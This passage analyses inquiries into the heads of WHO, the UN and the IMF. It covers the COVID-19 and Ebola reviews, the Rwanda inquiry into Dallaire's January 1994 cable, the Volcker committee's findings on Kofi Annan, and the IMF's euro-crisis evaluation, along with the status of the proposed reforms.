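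The panel said very little about Tedros himself. It recounted his actions without judging them, called the efforts of WHO's leadership and staff "unstinting", and attributed the problems to structure. It came closest to discussing his use of his powers when it remarked that the Director-General "nominally" has many of the necessary authorities but faces challenges in using them because global health is politically charged. The Ebola emails had likewise shown that officials had a legal power and political reasons for not using it. The panel did not say whether such pressures had affected Tedros in January 2020.

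### Recommendations for a stronger head

The panel recommended that the Director-General serve a single seven-year term. The existing rules allowed a five-year term and one re-election, so a Director-General seeking a second term needed the votes of governments that he or she might have to offend. The panel proposed the same change for WHO's regional directors.

The panel also wanted the World Health Assembly to give WHO explicit authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. WHO's investigators would get standing visas, samples of the pathogen and access to sites at short notice. In January 2020 they had needed China's permission to visit Wuhan. WHO's country office reached an agreement on the visit only on 15 January, and the team arrived five days later. One of the panel's co-chairs said of WHO, "All it can do is ask to be invited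 in," as reported in CKPG Today's *Panel*.

To protect WHO from donor pressure, the panel proposed raising member states' compulsory fees until they covered two-thirds of the base budget, and barring donors from reserving their money for particular purposes. It also recommended that WHO publish its criteria for declaring future health emergencies, disclose the Emergency Committee's members and working methods, and, on the day it declares an emergency, advise each country what to do.

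These changes would make it easier for a head to offend a powerful state, but they would also remove some of the few ways states can penalize a head. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal point out that a critical review could affect the election of a Director-General, but a head who cannot stand again would not face that risk. Governments would also find it harder to punish a bad decision by withholding money. That may be a fair exchange, because states can just as easily use both sanctions to punish a good decision, but it makes deciding what should replace them more urgent.

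As a partial answer, the panel proposed a Standing Committee for Emergencies within the Executive Board to strengthen the Board's capacity to govern. The panel did not say whether this committee should examine the Director-General's decisions afterwards.

### The parallel IHR Review Committee

The IHR Review Committee on COVID-19 worked over the same months. Its chair, Lothar Wieler, led Germany's public health institute and so played a large part in his own country's response. By March 2021 the committee had held 23 closed virtual meetings and six open ones, and had interviewed the chair of the Emergency Committee (Wieler 2021, *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR*). Its final report, document A74/9 Add.1, reached the Health Assembly in May.

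Both reviews found that many countries had been badly prepared and that the alert system needed to work faster. They also recommended more reliable funding for WHO, regular reviews in which countries would examine one another's preparedness, and a new international agreement on pandemics to support the IHR. These shared conclusions are not fully independent, because the panel was in touch with the committee throughout.

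They differed over the treaty. According to the World Federation of Public Health Associations' *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the committee thought the regulations largely sound and blamed poor implementation more. The IHR committee on Ebola had reached much the same conclusion in 2016. Experts appointed under a treaty to examine how it works may be inclined to defend it, though two committees are too few to show a pattern.

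Each review correctly identifies a different failure. The regulations already required states to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, but states implemented this poorly, scoring themselves at only 64 out of 100 on average. The inaction of February was a separate problem because, as the panel noted, the regulations do not oblige states to act once the Director-General has declared a PHEIC. A government could therefore do almost nothing that month without breaking them.

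The committee also proposed a new public warning, the World Alert and Response Notice, for events that fall short of a PHEIC. It resembles the intermediate alert that the Ebola panel had wanted, and raises the same doubt about whether officials would dare to use it.

### The missing question of WHO's own accountability

The panel called national governments the "primary duty-bearers" in a pandemic. Neither review addressed how WHO should answer for its own powers. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal see both the emphasis on governments and this omission as part of WHO's old habit of presenting itself as the body that encourages or enforces compliance, and seldom as one that must also account for its conduct.

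WHO's response to COVID-19 also shows how its emergency powers can grow. On 19 April 2021, a few weeks before the two reviews appeared, WHO issued temporary recommendations that called on states to regulate live-animal markets more strictly and discourage the sale or import of risky wild animals. The advice may well have been sensible, and no state had to follow it. But it concerned the causes of future outbreaks more than the spread of COVID-19, and the International Health Regulations do not expressly provide for using temporary recommendations for such long-term purposes. The decision came too late for either review to reasonably examine it, but a standing procedure for reviewing the use of emergency powers could have done so.

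Their criticism of the panel is a little too sweeping. The panel proposed a Global Health Threats Council, led by heads of state and government, that would "hold actors accountable", partly by publishing progress reports. "Actors" is broad enough to include WHO, but the panel did not explain how the council would judge a Director-General's decision to raise or delay an alarm. It also recommended that future emergency declarations rest on the precautionary principle where warranted, which would mean acting on weaker evidence. A Director-General with that freedom will raise more false alarms, and states will have more reason to ask for an explanation.

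A broader complaint was that nobody had been held accountable for the failures of early 2020. The panel had said openly that it did not intend to assign blame. Mark Dybul, a panel member who had led the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, replied that looking forward served the world better. This was a serious argument in May 2021, because vaccines were scarce and the panel needed governments to share them. A public quarrel over January 2020 might have delayed urgent help.

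Dybul's argument is a weaker reason for leaving gaps in the factual account. Reviewers can postpone judging individuals and still record who decided what, so that someone else can judge later. As with Ebola, the right remedy also depends on those facts. If Tedros waited because the committee disagreed, he may have needed clearer guidance on acting without its support. If he waited because he feared losing China's cooperation, longer terms and more secure funding would be more relevant.

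### WHO's private complaints about China

Evidence on this point was public before either review began. In June 2020 the Associated Press (AP) reported on internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings from that January. WHO was publicly praising China for sharing information quickly while its officials complained privately that they were not getting enough data to assess how the virus spread. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said Chinese authorities were giving WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, wanted to put more pressure on China and feared a repeat of SARS.

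AP also found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public. The panel's final report likewise states that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January and that a sequence from Shanghai became public on 11 January. But the panel listed these dates without comment and did not mention that WHO's staff had been frustrated. It had reviewed WHO's internal correspondence, so it probably could have checked AP's account.

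The omission is partly unfair to WHO. AP's reporting undermines the accusation that WHO knowingly helped China hide the outbreak, because it shows officials pressing for data they had no power to demand. It also suggests that WHO praised China publicly to get more data. Tedros could reasonably have feared that criticizing China openly would end what cooperation there was.

The tactic disadvantaged other governments, however. They were deciding how far to trust the reassuring figures from Wuhan, and WHO's praise gave them no reason to suspect that its own experts found the data inadequate. The complaints also bear on the meeting of 22 January, because a lack of firm evidence was a weaker reason to delay the alarm if senior staff knew that China was holding back information. A reviewer should have asked whether the Emergency Committee knew about the complaints, and what Tedros knew when he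 praised China.

AP's account supports the panel's proposal that WHO should be able to publish without a government's approval, but it also shows the proposal's limits. Article 10 of the IHR already allowed WHO to share what it knew with other states if a government refused to collaborate and the risk was serious enough. WHO had publicly rebuked China in 2003, when its legal powers were weaker. In 2020 it praised China instead, and a Director-General who makes that choice may not use a new power to publish.

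## Establishing who decided: Rwanda, Oil-for-Food and the euro crisis

The reviews of WHO found that it had raised alarms late, but they rarely established what the Director-General knew while delaying them. UN inquiries have come closer to answering that kind of question. In 1999 an inquiry into the genocide in Rwanda traced one warning through UN headquarters and named the officials who had handled it. In 2005 a committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made findings on what Kofi Annan, then the serving Secretary-General, had known about a contract with his son's employer. The IMF's evaluators had less success, reporting in 2016 that they could not establish who had made some of its decisions in the euro crisis.

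### The cable of 11 January 1994

In October 1993 the UN Security Council created a peacekeeping force, the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's government and a rebel movement. The following April, Hutu extremists began killing members of the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutus. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days, and UNAMIR, with about 2,500 troops, did little to stop the massacres.

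Annan headed UN peacekeeping at the time, under Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali. In 1999, by then Secretary-General himself, he proposed an independent inquiry, which the Security Council supported. Annan appointed the three members: Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden; Han Sung-Joo, a former foreign minister of South Korea; and Rufus Kupolati, a retired Nigerian general. Like WHO's Directors-General, he chose the people who would judge his own conduct. Under the terms of reference, they were to establish the facts and draw up a chronology, with unrestricted access to UN documents and staff.

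The inquiry's report, which the United Nations published that December as document S/1999/1257, reconstructs how UN officials handled a cable from UNAMIR's Canadian commander, Brigadier-General Roméo Dallaire. Dallaire sent it on 11 January 1994, three months before the genocide, to tell Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser in New York, that he had made contact with an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia. The informant said 1,700 trained men were spread around Kigali, the capital. He had orders to register all the Tutsi in the city and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force.

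The informant offered to show UNAMIR a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire announced he would act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on protecting the informant. He added that the offer might be a trap.

Baril showed the cable to Annan, to Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, and to Hedi Annabi, who ran the department's Africa section. Headquarters told UNAMIR to do nothing until it had clear guidance, and then ruled that a raid would exceed the force's mandate. It instructed Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the UN's political representative in Rwanda, to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana and brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. Booh Booh heard that after the president of the ruling party found out what the UN knew, he ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

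The inquiry did not criticize the refusal to allow a raid. Dallaire thought the mandate permitted one and his superiors in New York did not, but the Security Council had deliberately left out a proposal that UNAMIR help to recover weapons. In the inquiry's view, the serious mistakes were in who was told about the cable and how officials followed up. Dallaire should have addressed it to more senior officials. Annan and Riza recognized its importance, as their cautious replies showed, but did not brief Boutros-Ghali. Nobody told the Security Council, even in February, when UNAMIR reported that Habyarimana had done nothing. The inquiry found it "incomprehensible" that officials had not followed up more forcefully. If they believed the mandate ruled out raids, they should have told the Council that it was too weak.

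Officials had one partial excuse. Rwanda's government had joined the Security Council that January, and Secretariat staff told the inquiry that its presence limited what they felt able to report. When the Council later debated the inquiry, the Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, replied that they should have informed the other 14 members (United Nations, 2000).

The inquiry's members sounded more lenient in person than in their report. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), Han told reporters that the Secretariat could hardly have concluded from the cable that a genocide was coming. Yet the inquiry had written that the cable pointed to a plan to exterminate Tutsi. The two statements are compatible, because an unconfirmed report of a plan does not make its execution certain. But informing the Council would have had almost no downside, so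 by the test used for the influenza alarm, it was worth doing even if the informant was probably lying.

### What the inquiry said about Annan and Boutros-Ghali

The replies to Dallaire went out in Annan's name over Riza's signature. The inquiry explained that this was common practice, since Riza handled the Rwanda mission from day to day. It did not say whether Annan had approved each reply before Riza sent it, so a reader cannot tell how much of the instructions Annan decided himself and how much he left to his deputy. This omission hardly matters for judging the failure to brief the Secretary-General, because both men knew of the cable and either could have told him.

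Boutros-Ghali's knowledge is harder to establish. His office routinely received all cables, and the inquiry found a copy of this one in the office's files, but he said that nobody showed it to him until later. The inquiry did not explain who in his office had read it or why it went no further. It also recorded that in December 1993 Boutros-Ghali had asked James Jonah, a senior official for political affairs, to warn Habyarimana that the UN knew of plans to kill members of the opposition. Jonah never learned where the information came from. This episode suggests that the Secretary-General had some warning of organized killing a month before Dallaire's cable, but the inquiry does not discuss it again in its conclusions.

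If Boutros-Ghali did not see the cable, he missed information that would have given him reason not to threaten a withdrawal. On 14 January he told Habyarimana by telephone that the UN might have to withdraw its force unless the parties made progress in forming a transitional government. He repeated the threat to Habyarimana's envoy on 1 March. But extremists wanted the peacekeepers gone, as Dallaire's informant had indicated, and the inquiry concluded that the threat might have encouraged them to obstruct the peace process.

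The inquiry's main criticism of Boutros-Ghali was that, in the weeks after the killing began, he could have done more to persuade the Security Council to reinforce UNAMIR. He knew of the main developments from almost daily cables, but he was away from New York for much of that time, and a deputy could not make the case with the same authority. On 21 April the Council instead cut the force to a small remnant. The inquiry credited him with asking the Council eight days later to reconsider, and with being among the first international leaders to call the killings genocide.

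The inquiry could question both men, who appear in the list of interviewees published with its report (United Nations, 1999). It had less access to national governments. It saw only the papers they chose to provide and could not interview Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN in 1994. But it did trace one decision from the field to the Council. Dallaire's planning mission estimated that Rwanda needed 4,500 troops. The Secretariat expected the Council to refuse and reduced the figure to 2,548 before asking. The United States had suggested 100. The inquiry placed responsibility first on the Secretariat and then on the governments that had pressed it, though it thought the Secretariat had probably judged the Council correctly.

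Annan responded on the day of publication. In the United Nations' *Kofi Annan Emphasizes Commitment to Enabling UN Never Again to Fail* (1999), he accepted all the conclusions, including those about Secretariat officials, "of whom I myself was one". The inquiry had faulted him and the official who later became his chief of staff for not briefing the Secretary-General at the time. When a reporter asked Carlsson whether Annan had been negligent, Carlsson answered that the inquiry's job was to find out the truth, not to enforce accountability. The Security Council first met to consider the report four months later, in April 2000, and mainly discussed troops, mandates and political will.

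### Preserving the records

Riza's files became an issue in the next major inquiry. From 1996 the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq sold more than $64 billion of oil through the programme, and Saddam Hussein's government took illegal surcharges and kickbacks from the companies involved. In April 2004 Annan appointed Volcker, the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swiss law professor Mark Pieth to investigate. They examined the management of a seven-year programme more than command in an emergency, but they investigated a serving head far more thoroughly than any WHO review has.

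The Security Council endorsed the committee in Resolution 1538 and called on all states to cooperate. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) describes a staff of more than 75 from 28 countries, including lawyers and forensic accountants. The committee had interviewed over 1,100 people, companies and governments and collected more than 12 million pages, but it had no subpoena power. Annan could instruct UN staff to cooperate, but governments and private citizens could refuse. Russia, China and some parts of the US government withheld important information.

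Even inside the UN, the committee lost evidence. *Second Interim Report* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) records that on 12 April 2004 Riza asked the heads of nine UN agencies in writing to preserve all their records on the programme. On 21 April the Council adopted its resolution. The next day Riza's assistant, who was short of filing space, asked to shred his chronological files for 1997 to 1999, and he agreed. On 1 June Annan ordered all UN staff to keep every document related to the programme, but the shredding in Riza's office continued until December.

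The committee first interviewed Riza on 20 December. He did not mention the shredding, although the investigators asked about filing and repeated their request for papers they expected to find in those files. He telephoned two days later to tell them. He said he had not connected his decision with the investigation. Some of the evidence fits that explanation, since the request to shred the files came from his assistant and Riza produced the note recording his approval. But the files covered the years in which the programme awarded the contract to the employer of Annan's son and Annan asked Riza to look into it. Whatever Riza intended, the shredded papers might have helped to clear or incriminate Annan.

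An order to preserve records should therefore go out no later than the announcement of an inquiry, and someone outside the head's office should check that staff obey it. In this case the general order came almost six weeks after the Council's resolution. It did not stop the shredding, because Riza and his assistant had not discussed the shredding again after April.

Important papers were missing from the IMF's official files. Its Independent Evaluation Office, a permanent unit that examines the organization's work, began studying the loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal in early 2015. Takagi (2016), who led the team, reported in *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* that staff had prepared many documents outside the regular channels and had sometimes kept them in personal files. The evaluators could find no written record of some sensitive matters. In some instances,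 they could not determine who had made a decision, what information had been available, or how far the staff, as opposed to the IMF's management, had been responsible.

A preservation order protects only records that exist. Carlsson's inquiry had the same problem with telephone calls, which UN officials used regularly alongside cables but which left little trace in the archives. Investigators depend on record-keeping habits formed before the crisis, such as noting who took part in a decisive call and what they agreed.

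### How much proof a finding needs

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before an inquiry makes a finding. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not. Carlsson's inquiry stated no standard when it described its methods. It did not need one for the cable, because documents showed who had received it and how they had replied. The Volcker committee had to decide what Annan had known, and the people best placed to say had an interest in denying that he knew anything.

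In December 1998 the UN gave a Swiss company, Cotecna, the contract to inspect humanitarian goods entering Iraq. Cotecna had employed Annan's son Kojo since 1995, and Annan knew it. Father and son spoke as often as once a week. In September 1998, shortly before the UN invited bids, Kojo arranged a private meeting between his father and Cotecna's chairman, Elie Massey. The Secretary-General and Massey both said they had discussed Massey's idea of a lottery to raise money for the UN. Michael Wilson, a Cotecna vice-president, at first told investigators that he had spoken to Annan that autumn about the company's interest in the contract.

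The committee found no evidence that Annan had influenced the award of the contract to Cotecna, the lowest bidder. It found the evidence "not reasonably sufficient" to show that he knew the company was bidding. It was firmer about his response in January 1999, when London's *Sunday Telegraph* asked about his son's job. Annan had Riza look into the matter, and the UN's head of management, Joseph Connor, reported back within a day. The committee called this inquiry inadequate. It held that Annan should have referred the case to the UN's internal investigators or its lawyers, and that a proper investigation would probably have prevented the renewal of Cotecna's contract. This finding did not depend on what Annan had known in 1998, because he undoubtedly knew of the allegation by January 1999.

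Volcker and colleagues reinvestigated the middle finding after a memorandum by Wilson, dated 4 December 1998, soon came to light. It described "discussions" about the bid with the Secretary-General and his entourage. In September 2005 they kept to their finding, reporting that other witnesses did not support the memorandum, that Wilson himself had disowned it, and that Cotecna had not acted on it. Telephone records showed that Kojo Annan had called the UN's procurement department in the autumn of 1998 and his father at other times, but the pattern of calls did not clearly suggest that he and his father had discussed the bid.

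That consistency is a good reason to fix a standard in advance, since otherwise the verdict could change with each new press report. But "reasonably sufficient" is so vague that readers cannot tell whether the committee thought Annan probably had not known or thought the evidence evenly balanced. The committee's lack of powers also partly explains the lack of proof. Kojo Annan gave it heavily redacted statements from a single bank account and refused a second interview. The statements showed some $306,000 in payments that might or might not have come from Cotecna, and the committee could not make him explain them.

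The day the second interim report appeared, Annan claimed full exoneration in the United Nations' *‘Inquiry Has Cleared Me of Any Wrongdoing’, Says Secretary-General* (2005). His claim was fair on the charge that he had steered the contract to Cotecna. It was too strong on the question of what he had known, which the committee had left unproved, and it did not fit the criticism of his conduct in 1999.

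Others doubted that a committee Annan had chosen could judge him. After the first interim report, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, told the US Congress that it had major concerns about the independence and objectivity of a "U.N.-appointed investigation". According to the United Nations (2005), Annan told reporters in March that he had appointed the committee because he wanted the full truth "without fear or favour". The committee's later criticism of him weakens the suspicion that he controlled it, and it published enough detail for sceptics to reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

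### Letting the people criticized answer

Under its procedure, the Volcker committee wrote to each person or company before publishing an adverse finding about them. They could reply in writing, meet the committee, or both. The committee considered the replies before finalizing its text, and printed those that the respondents wanted published.

Annan received his notice on 21 March 2005. He sent a written answer, met the committee on 26 March and then made another submission. The committee kept its view that his 1999 inquiry was inadequate and published its report on 29 March. Eight days is a short time to answer a finding that could end a career, though Annan had a lawyer and had already given several interviews. Kojo Annan, Connor and Cotecna had 15 days.

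The procedure lets an inquiry correct its errors, and it can also produce evidence, because people who see a damaging conclusion in writing have a strong reason to look for documents that disprove it. Annan's reply included a declaration from Hans Corell, formerly the UN's chief lawyer, that he had spoken to Connor about the Cotecna matter. The committee noted that Corell had said the opposite in an earlier interview. The IMF's evaluators received some sensitive documents only after they had circulated a draft to staff and the Managing Director had intervened at the evaluators' request.

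Cotecna complained that the committee had broken its own guidelines on notice by refusing to show it the records Kojo Annan had supplied of possible payments. Volcker and colleagues answered that they were not yet making any finding about those payments. That was a reasonable distinction, but they still published the figure, and readers might well treat it as an accusation. A right of reply is of little use to somebody who cannot see the evidence, but an inquiry that hands over everything may expose its witnesses or let suspects match their stories.

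Carlsson's account of his methods mentions no comparable procedure. In Rwanda's case, such a procedure could have settled whether Annan had approved the cables that Riza signed, by obtaining a formal reply from him. It might also have led Boutros-Ghali's office to explain what happened to its copy.

### The head's own acts and failures of supervision

The head of an organization may be at fault for what he or she did or failed to do, or for not noticing and correcting other people's failures. Reviewers have to show what the head knew to establish personal fault, but to establish a failure of supervision they have to show what the head should have known and whether he or she had the means to step in.

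The Volcker committee treated Cotecna and the running of the programme as separate subjects. Its September report dealt at length with Benon Sevan, who directed the UN office in charge of the programme and repeatedly failed to report or act on violations of the sanctions. The report found that Annan and his deputy had supervised Sevan inadequately, made little effort to raise the violations with Iraqi officials, and failed to make sure that critical evidence reached the Security Council. The committee concluded that their "cumulative management performance" fell short of the standards the UN should strive to maintain.

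It also set out points in their defence. The Council had kept much of the operational control through a committee of diplomats that approved oil prices and reviewed individual contracts, so neither the Council nor the Secretariat was clearly in command. Governments choose a Secretary-General as a diplomat, not a manager, and press him to appoint their nationals. When Volcker presented the report to the Council, he criticized the Secretariat and spread the blame widely among member states and the Council, according to UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005).

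These arguments are a better excuse for weak supervision than for failing to pass on warnings. A Secretary-General may lack the staff to audit thousands of contracts, but can send a warning to the Council without any special talent for management. Annan's department had failed in the same way when it did not pass Dallaire's cable to the Council. In both cases the governing body shared the blame for a bad design, but it had not received information that might have led it to correct the design.

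Carlsson's inquiry made this distinction less clearly. It held the Secretariat "under the leadership of the Secretary-General" responsible for the UN's poor political analysis, which is a criticism of supervision, and it also faulted Boutros-Ghali's own advocacy in the Council. But it listed the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Council, UNAMIR and the wider membership as jointly responsible for the whole failure. Asked whether the Council and the Secretariat were shifting blame onto each other, Carlsson said, correctly, that no "mathematical formula" existed for dividing it. His inquiry did name those responsible for many of the separate failures, but its general conclusion gives little information about who should have done what.

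The IMF's Executive Board, a collective body that represents the member states, formally approved a loan of €30 billion to Greece in May 2010. Members can normally borrow up to 600 percent of their quota, which is based on the size of their economy, but this loan came to 3,212 percent. Rules dating from 2002 allowed a loan above the limit only if there was a high probability that the country could sustain its debt. The IMF did not think Greece met this condition. It changed the rule so that the loan could go ahead without Greece's creditors first taking losses, partly because it feared that the crisis would spread.

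Takagi and his team found that the IMF had followed its requirement to involve the Board early only "in a perfunctory manner", and had changed the rule without the usual careful review. They acknowledged that a fuller discussion might have led to the same loan, but thought it would have made the decision more legitimate. Because this criticism concerns how officials prepared the choice for the Board, it matters who those officials were. A Managing Director who overruled cautious staff would bear a different responsibility from one who accepted their advice, but the IMF's evaluators could not reliably make such distinctions because of gaps in its records.

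### The case for a standing evaluator

The IMF's evaluators had one advantage over the other inquiries because their office existed before the crisis. No Managing Director had to propose an investigation or find people to conduct it. WHO also has an evaluation office, but after Ebola it supported a panel that the Director-General had chosen. Unlike a temporary panel, a permanent office will need officials' files again, so it also has a reason to complain publicly when they obstruct it. Takagi's team described the obstacles it had met, and the office began working with IMF staff on a protocol for future evaluations.

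Although their office was permanent, the evaluators started nearly five years after the first loan to Greece, about as long as the UN waited to examine Rwanda. Under their terms of reference, they had to avoid interfering with current lending programmes. Several Board members and senior officials argued that this ruled out even the cancelled 2010 loan to Greece, because the loan that replaced it was still running. The Board had been more permissive in 2002, when it supported an evaluation of a loan to Brazil that was still in progress. The evaluators examined the 2010 loan but left out the second Greek loan and one to Cyprus. The dispute left them unsure how much cooperation to expect from the rest of the IMF.

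Their aims were also limited. They set out to draw lessons and examine how the IMF had reached its decisions, not to judge whether those decisions were right. They asked experienced insiders, including two former Managing Directors, to comment on their draft. Neither had run the IMF during the euro crisis, but they may have shared the outlook of those who had, much as public-health officials did on the influenza committee.

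The IMF's staff were also supposed to review each of these very large loans within a year of its end. They sent the Board their review of the 2010 Greek loan 14 months after the loan was cancelled. By May 2016, nearly two years after the Portuguese programme expired, they had still not finished reviewing it. An outside evaluator cannot rely on an organization to review itself on time, even when its own rules require it.

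The Board discussed the evaluation on 19 July 2016, and the office released it nine days later, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IEO Releases Report on the IMF and the Crises* (2016). In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office's Report* (2016), Christine Lagarde welcomed it as independent and in-depth. This was easier for her than it had been for Annan in 1999, because she took office after the IMF had approved all three loans. The Board gave each of the five recommendations full or qualified support. In the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up* (2016), Board members also praised the office for improving the IMF's ability to learn and its credibility with outsiders.

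Outsiders saw the evaluation as harsher criticism. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF “rebuked” over role in Troika and its lending* (2016) reported that a former Greek finance minister had called it a "brutal assessment", and highlighted the evaluators' complaints about obstruction. Both reactions have some basis. The evaluators were severe about the IMF's procedures and its optimistic forecasts for Greece and Portugal, but their report gave the Board little it could use to hold any particular official to account.

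A standing office would be most valuable at the start of a crisis, when officials are still creating the records. It could tell them on the first day which decisions to document and which files to keep, long before anyone had agreed to hold an inquiry or chosen its members. To do that, it would need a right to see files during the emergency. That right would be easy to contest under the IMF's rule against interfering with current programmes, but the office could avoid much of that interference by collecting evidence without publishing a verdict.

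## Getting the recommendations carried out

The reviewed organization usually publishes a management response, which is its written answer to the findings and recommendations, and member states discuss the report. But a governing body can welcome a review without acting on its recommendations. According to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, the Health Assembly accepted the 2016 report of the IHR committee on Ebola and took no further action.

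In July 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel complained that the influenza committee's 2011 recommendations were still not fully in place, and argued that the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if they had been. This is plausible for the shortages of staff and money at WHO in 2014, but less convincing for WHO's delay in raising the alarm, which owed a good deal to officials' fear of offending governments.

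Reviewers are partly to blame when their recommendations are too vague to follow. *Building on the Past* (2021), by the secretariat of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reviewed 16 sets of recommendations on outbreaks and concluded that only a minor part had been fully implemented. But about half of the recommendations were as general as "strengthening WHO", which made progress hard to determine. Around a third of the bodies that issued them had reported only since 2019 or had published only interim results. The low rate of implementation therefore reflects vague drafting and lack of time as well as neglect.

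### Seven reports on Ebola

By December 2016 there were more than 40 published examinations of the Ebola response. Moon, Leigh and colleagues compared seven of them in *Post-Ebola reforms*, a paper published in the *BMJ* in January 2017. They chose reports that looked beyond a single organization, country or sector, had a varied group of authors, and were publicly available. The last condition excluded internal reviews, so the comparison reveals little about changes WHO's staff proposed and made on their own.

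Three of the seven reviews came from bodies that Margaret Chan had set up: the interim panel, the IHR committee on Ebola, and an Advisory Group on reforming WHO's emergency work. The others came from the UN High-level Panel, the Harvard–LSHTM panel, a commission of the US National Academy of Medicine, and a group of academics led by Francesco Checchi.

All seven reviews attributed much of the slow response to poor compliance with the IHR and recommended strengthening WHO and the UN's humanitarian system. They broadly agreed that countries should not be the only judges of their own preparedness, and that governments needed stronger incentives to avoid needless travel and trade restrictions. Moon and colleagues found that the reviews also agreed on the need for an intermediate alert, more predictable funding, and a dedicated WHO emergency centre with separate oversight.

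The practical work had advanced furthest. WHO's new emergencies programme had already led responses to yellow fever in Angola and cholera in Haiti, and about 75 emergency medical teams were on standby. A new coalition to develop vaccines had raised $460 million towards a goal of $1 billion. But WHO had received only about 41 percent of the $1.24 billion it had requested for current emergencies and the wider programme, and it had not begun any major institutional reform.

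Sixteen of the 17 authors declared a connection with one of the reports or bodies they were discussing. Ilona Kickbusch had sat on the interim panel, Peter Piot had chaired the Harvard–LSHTM panel, and Checchi had led the academics' report. They were partly judging how well the world had followed their own advice, which gave them a reason to stress how much remained undone. This incentive hardly affects the sums of money they reported, which others can check. Their connections matter more for the agreement among the seven reports, because Lawrence Gostin served on two of the bodies and David Heymann, a member of one, wrote background papers for two others.

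### Where the main proposals stand

The table follows eight proposals from the reviews of Ebola and COVID-19.

| Proposal | Who had to act | What happened | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contingency fund of $100 million** | Donors | Launched in 2015; had received $31.5 million by December 2016 | Held $17.6 million in April 2026 |
| **Higher compulsory dues** | Health Assembly | Refused a 5% rise in 2015; agreed in 2022 to much larger increases in stages | Two rises of 20% approved; more under discussion in 2026 |
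| **Intermediate alert below a PHEIC** | Health Assembly, by amending the IHR | The 2024 amendments added a level above the PHEIC | No formal lower level |
| **Outside assessment of countries** | WHO, then each country | WHO issued an assessment tool in 2016; 34 countries assessed by that December | Still voluntary |
| **Sanctions for excessive travel and trade restrictions** | Health Assembly | WHO discussed standards with other organizations | None in the amended IHR |
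| **Single seven-year term for the Director-General** | Member states | Tedros began a second five-year term in 2022 | Not adopted |
| **Single emergencies programme** | Director-General, with a budget from the Assembly | Created in 2016 | Operating, with heavy staff losses |
| **Independent oversight of the programme** | Director-General | Committee created in 2016 | Permanent since 2023 |

The $31.5 million was what donors had paid into the contingency fund by the end of 2016, whereas the later figures are balances, which fall whenever WHO uses the fund as intended. WHO's *Status of implementation of the recommendations* (2024) put the balance at about $68 million at the start of 2023. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, reports that WHO released $29.4 million for 24 emergencies in 2025 but took in only $10.6 million.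 The fund has therefore sent help quickly to many places, but its original design is a weakness. The Ebola panel wanted all the money to come from voluntary contributions, so donors have to refill the fund after each emergency, when their attention has often moved elsewhere.

Moon and colleagues calculated that the proposed 5 percent rise in dues would have lifted the guaranteed share of WHO's budget only from about 20 to 21 percent. The Health Assembly refused it in May 2015, although the interim panel noted that a significant number of members favoured an increase. The panel asked governments to reconsider the rise in 2016, but they did not debate it in substance. In 2022 they agreed to raise dues gradually, aiming to cover half of the 2022–2023 base budget by 2030–2031, although the Independent Panel had asked for two-thirds.

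This has not made WHO's finances secure. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark (2025) report in *The power to lead for a safer world* that the announced withdrawal of the United States contributed to a 21 percent cut in WHO's budget for 2026–2027. Dues now cover a larger share of the budget partly because the total has shrunk. According to Global Policy Forum's *The battle for global health supremacy*, most of the budget in 2026 still came from voluntary contributions that donors had reserved for particular purposes, and the reforms under discussion included further increases in dues.

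Two more bodies took up the interim panel's idea of an intermediate alert. In 2020 Nebehay reported for Reuters that WHO's oversight committee wanted a multi-tiered system to warn countries earlier, and the IHR committee on COVID-19 proposed its alert notice the following year. In 2024 governments added a "pandemic emergency", which gives "pandemic" a legal meaning. But it ranks above the PHEIC, so it does not help a Director-General who is reluctant to raise the first alarm.

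Sanctions were less likely to be adopted, because the many governments that had gone beyond WHO's advice during Ebola would have had to vote to penalize conduct like their own. WHO discussed standards and enforcement with the organizations responsible for trade, aviation and shipping, but by early 2017 they had announced nothing. The amended IHR, in force since September 2025, set up a committee of states to promote implementation, but the committee cannot punish anyone.

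Outside assessment succeeded because it was voluntary. Under a scheme WHO introduced in February 2016, foreign experts examine whether a country can detect and contain an outbreak. Moon and colleagues called the first 34 assessments substantial progress on a politically sensitive matter. Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the countries assessed, but Guinea, where the Ebola epidemic had begun, had not yet scheduled a visit. The assessments also do not provide money for the recommended improvements. *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, cites an unnamed official in pandemic finance who calls the assessments very useful but doubts that they achieve much without political will and incentives.

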